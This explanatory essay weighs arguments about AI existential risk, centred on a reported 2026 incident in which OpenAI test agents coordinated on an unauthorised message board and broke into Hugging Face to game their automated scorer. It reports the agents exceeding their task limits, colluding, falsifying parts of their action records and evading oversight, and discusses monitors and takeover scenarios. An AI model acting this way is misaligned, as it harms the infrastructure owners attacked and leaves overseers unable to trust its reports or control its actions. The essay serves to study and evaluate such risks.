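Some critics think people don't need to settle these disputes yet. The philosophical analysis *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) calls this the "checkpoints for intervention" argument. Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which called for a pause in 2023, but the paper sets out the objection's premises so that readers can judge it for themselves.

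According to the objection, a superintelligent system could threaten humanity only after people had passed several checkpoints:

- They would have to build the system.
- They would have to give up control of the resources it needs.
- They would have to automate the whole economy.
- They would have to let it reach weapons of mass destruction.
- They would have to fail to switch it off.

People could still change course at each checkpoint. The psychologist Steven Pinker's advice about an all-powerful, malevolent computer was "don't build one". Blake Richards and his co-authors argued that a superintelligent system would need people to supply its energy and chips, so it would have a reason to keep them alive. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, suggested in 2016 that people would notice the danger and turn the computers off. By 2023 he considered AI an existential risk, though mainly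 because of misuse.

Swoboda and colleagues doubt that people could do much once a superintelligent system existed. They argue that it would be better than people at planning and persuasion, so it could earn money, break into computer systems, copy itself and prepare for attempts to shut it down. This reply depends heavily on how superintelligence is defined. Even a brilliant planner would still need people to run chip factories, so Richards's point might hold for a while. But that protection would end when machines could run the factories, and many companies are trying to build such machines.

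Swoboda and colleagues find the checkpoint before superintelligence more promising, but to use it, people must recognise that they are about to build something dangerous and then cooperate to stop. They think both steps could fail, because new abilities can appear unexpectedly and competition encourages developers to play down the risks. No AI laboratory joined the pause proposed in 2023.

Having several checkpoints helps only if they would fail for different reasons. Suppose people have a 60% chance of stopping a dangerous system at each of five checkpoints. If the checkpoints are independent, the system has about a 1% chance (0.4 to the fifth power) of getting past all of them. If people misjudge the system in the same way every time, that chance could be as high as 40%.

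### The Hugging Face attack as evidence

The July attack on Hugging Face provides a partial test of these views. On 26 August OpenAI published its account, and METR published an independent investigation with Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents on the unauthorised message board had joined the attack. They were mainly looking for information about the automated scorer that would grade their tests. Many had been given impossible tasks and were searching for a general way to cheat.

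Many of the agents noted in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their assignment, but took part anyway. Some also falsified small parts of the records of their actions. In every case METR saw, the stated purpose was to deceive the scorer, not people. The scorer didn't perform the check they expected, so the attack didn't improve their results.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the attack a "warning shot". The company had run the tests with fewer safeguards than its public products have. When it later added ChatGPT's usual instructions and supporting software, the agents' tendency to compromise infrastructure fell more than 100-fold in some tests. OpenAI also concluded that its current monitoring system would have raised the alarm more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face.

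These findings are reassuring, but they come from the company itself and from tests it designed with hindsight. A 100-fold reduction may not be enough when a company runs so many agents. If 5% of 20,000 agents would misbehave without the safeguards, ten would still misbehave with them, and one agent was enough to start the message board.

The attack is also evidence about the checkpoints objection. In late May, an OpenAI team noticed agents exchanging messages and using the internet without permission. On 5 July the security team opened an investigation and, while repairing the affected service, wiped the agents' message board without understanding its significance. The agents had a new board by 8 July and got into Hugging Face on 11 July, but OpenAI's security alert came only on 19 July.

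People had at least two chances to stop the agents and missed both, which supports Swoboda and colleagues' doubts about recognising danger. The aftermath gives less support to their doubts about whether developers would stop. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release, and in late August it was still holding back its largest planned training run. One company can pause after its own failure more easily than several can agree to pause beforehand, but OpenAI's pause was more than the 2023 letter had achieved.

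#### How people read it

Bengio saw the attack as confirmation of his fears. "People like me have been expecting this for a long time," he told AFP. He warned of agents that could get through security barriers and enter any company.

Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, writes in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026) that she had expected something much smaller. She thought a few agents had broken out separately to steal the answers. Compared with the cheating known six months earlier, she felt the attack was "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She fears that agents could next set up a hidden base inside an AI company, weaken its security and influence the models it develops afterwards. Because they might hide better next time, she isn't sure people will get another warning this clear.

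Her percentage isn't a probability, and the remaining distance could be the hardest part. Christiano also thinks the agents fell short of a takeover attempt, but both consider the episode a reason for more concern. Antena 3's *Coșmarul AI-ului scăpat de sub control* reports that Russell was most worried because the agents together did things no single agent could have done. If so, testing agents one at a time won't reveal what a large group might do.

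Other readers were calmer. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *OpenAI’s disconcerting hack of HuggingFace*, stresses that the system was cheating on a test and hadn't set itself a high-level goal, which he finds "at least a bit less scary". He still expects more such incidents. Haldar, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Hack*, calls the attack more a systems problem than an alignment problem. Better isolation might well have prevented it, but poor isolation doesn't explain why agents ignored task limits they had recognised.

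Hindustan Times' *Making AI safer is not impossible* reports similar attacks on outside organisations by systems from several laboratories, including one that Britain's AI Security Institute launched accidentally during a test. In one case, an Anthropic model mistakenly treated the attack as a simulation. The OpenAI case is more alarming because the agents had identified their target as real.

#### How far should it change an estimate?

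Pueyo argues in *The Dress Rehearsal of AI Killing Us All* that people who fear doom had predicted exactly what happened when an AI system escaped its confinement, so their other predictions are now more likely to be true. The escape supports those predictions only to the extent that people who don't fear doom expected something different. But researchers had known for at least a decade that AI systems find unintended ways to score well.

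Suppose someone gives the pessimists' theory a 10% chance of being true and thinks an incident like this was 80% likely if the theory is true. If they think the incident was 40% likely if the theory is false, they should raise their 10% to about 18%. If they think it was 70% likely, they should raise it only to about 11%. People who agree on all the facts can therefore draw quite different lessons, and it is hard to check who is right because few of them wrote down their expectations in advance.

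An incident could also make disaster less likely by frightening people into taking precautions. The economist Noah Smith discussed this possibility several months before the attack, in a part of his interview with Shapira, *This Top Economist's P(Doom) Just Shot Up 10x!*, headed "Why Incidents of Rogue AI Lower P(Doom)". But in the same interview he put the risk of extinction or the collapse of civilisation at about 10%, mainly because someone might use an AI agent to create a deadly virus. He had previously put the risk of extinction at 0.1%.

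The hopeful and the worried readings can both be partly right:

Risk = chance that a dangerous system appears × chance that people fail to stop it

Suppose a person starts with 40% and 25%, which gives a risk of 10%. After the attack, they raise the first number to 60%. If they also expect better precautions and cut the second to 15%, the risk falls to 9%, but if they cut it only to 20%, the risk rises to 12%. An incident can therefore be bad news about AI systems and still lower the risk of catastrophe, as long as people respond well enough.

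It is too early to judge the response to the attack. OpenAI strengthened its monitoring and isolation. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* describes a new version of a bill in the US Congress that would require safety cases, incident reports and audits, though it adds that it may be too soon to credit the attack for this. But on 14 September, President Trump dismissed warnings about AI's risks as "hoaxes".

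#### What it shows about superintelligence

The attack shows that current agents can cooperate against their developers' intentions and that a leading company can fail to understand the signs for weeks. At least some kinds of loss of control are therefore no longer science fiction.

The attack doesn't show that the agents had lasting goals beyond their tests, or that a superintelligent system would behave the same way. A more capable system might respect limits better, or it might hide its violations better. Some of OpenAI's agents refused to join the attack and called it unethical. METR did not investigate whether the attack was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, or how training produced the behaviour.

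Researchers could investigate all of these. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR thinks outsiders would need to run the models themselves, reproduce the behaviour, interview staff and search the training data for similar cases. They could also train models without certain parts of the data to see whether the behaviour disappeared. In August METR couldn't run the main model involved, which OpenAI had quarantined.

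### Findings that should change minds

Some news should hardly change anyone's estimate of the risk. If the risk of catastrophe were 1% a year, a year without one would be 99% likely, compared with 100% if there were no risk. Someone who considered these two possibilities equally likely should, after such a year, lower the probability that the risk is 1% only from 50% to about 49.7%. A rise in the median answer to a survey is also weak evidence unless the respondents have learned something new.

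More useful findings would be direct evidence about whether people can control advanced AI and correct a serious mistake. They would be most convincing if outsiders could check them and a dangerous system would have trouble faking them.

| Subject | Would lower concern | Would raise concern |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Weaker monitors keep catching deliberate misbehaviour by much more capable systems | Monitors catch less as the gap in ability grows |
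| Hidden goals | Inspectors reliably find goals that other researchers have secretly trained into a model | Models pass inspection with those goals intact |
| Training | Researchers find the cause of misbehaviour, and removing it also works in stronger models | The misbehaviour returns in a form that is harder to detect |
| Tests | Behaviour in tests accurately predicts behaviour in use | Models behave well mainly when they recognise a test |
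| Incidents | Better searches find fewer and milder cases, and developers stop them sooner | Agents deceive people to avoid correction, or pursue goals that outlast their tasks |
| Speed | AI research runs into obstacles that automation doesn't remove | AI systems improve their successors faster and faster with little human help |
| Safe design | A full-sized system meets a stated limit on risk, and previously worried experts accept the evidence | Experiments refute the assumptions behind the leading designs |
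| Human response | Rival developers stop when a model crosses a threshold agreed in advance | Developers raise the threshold or carry on regardless |
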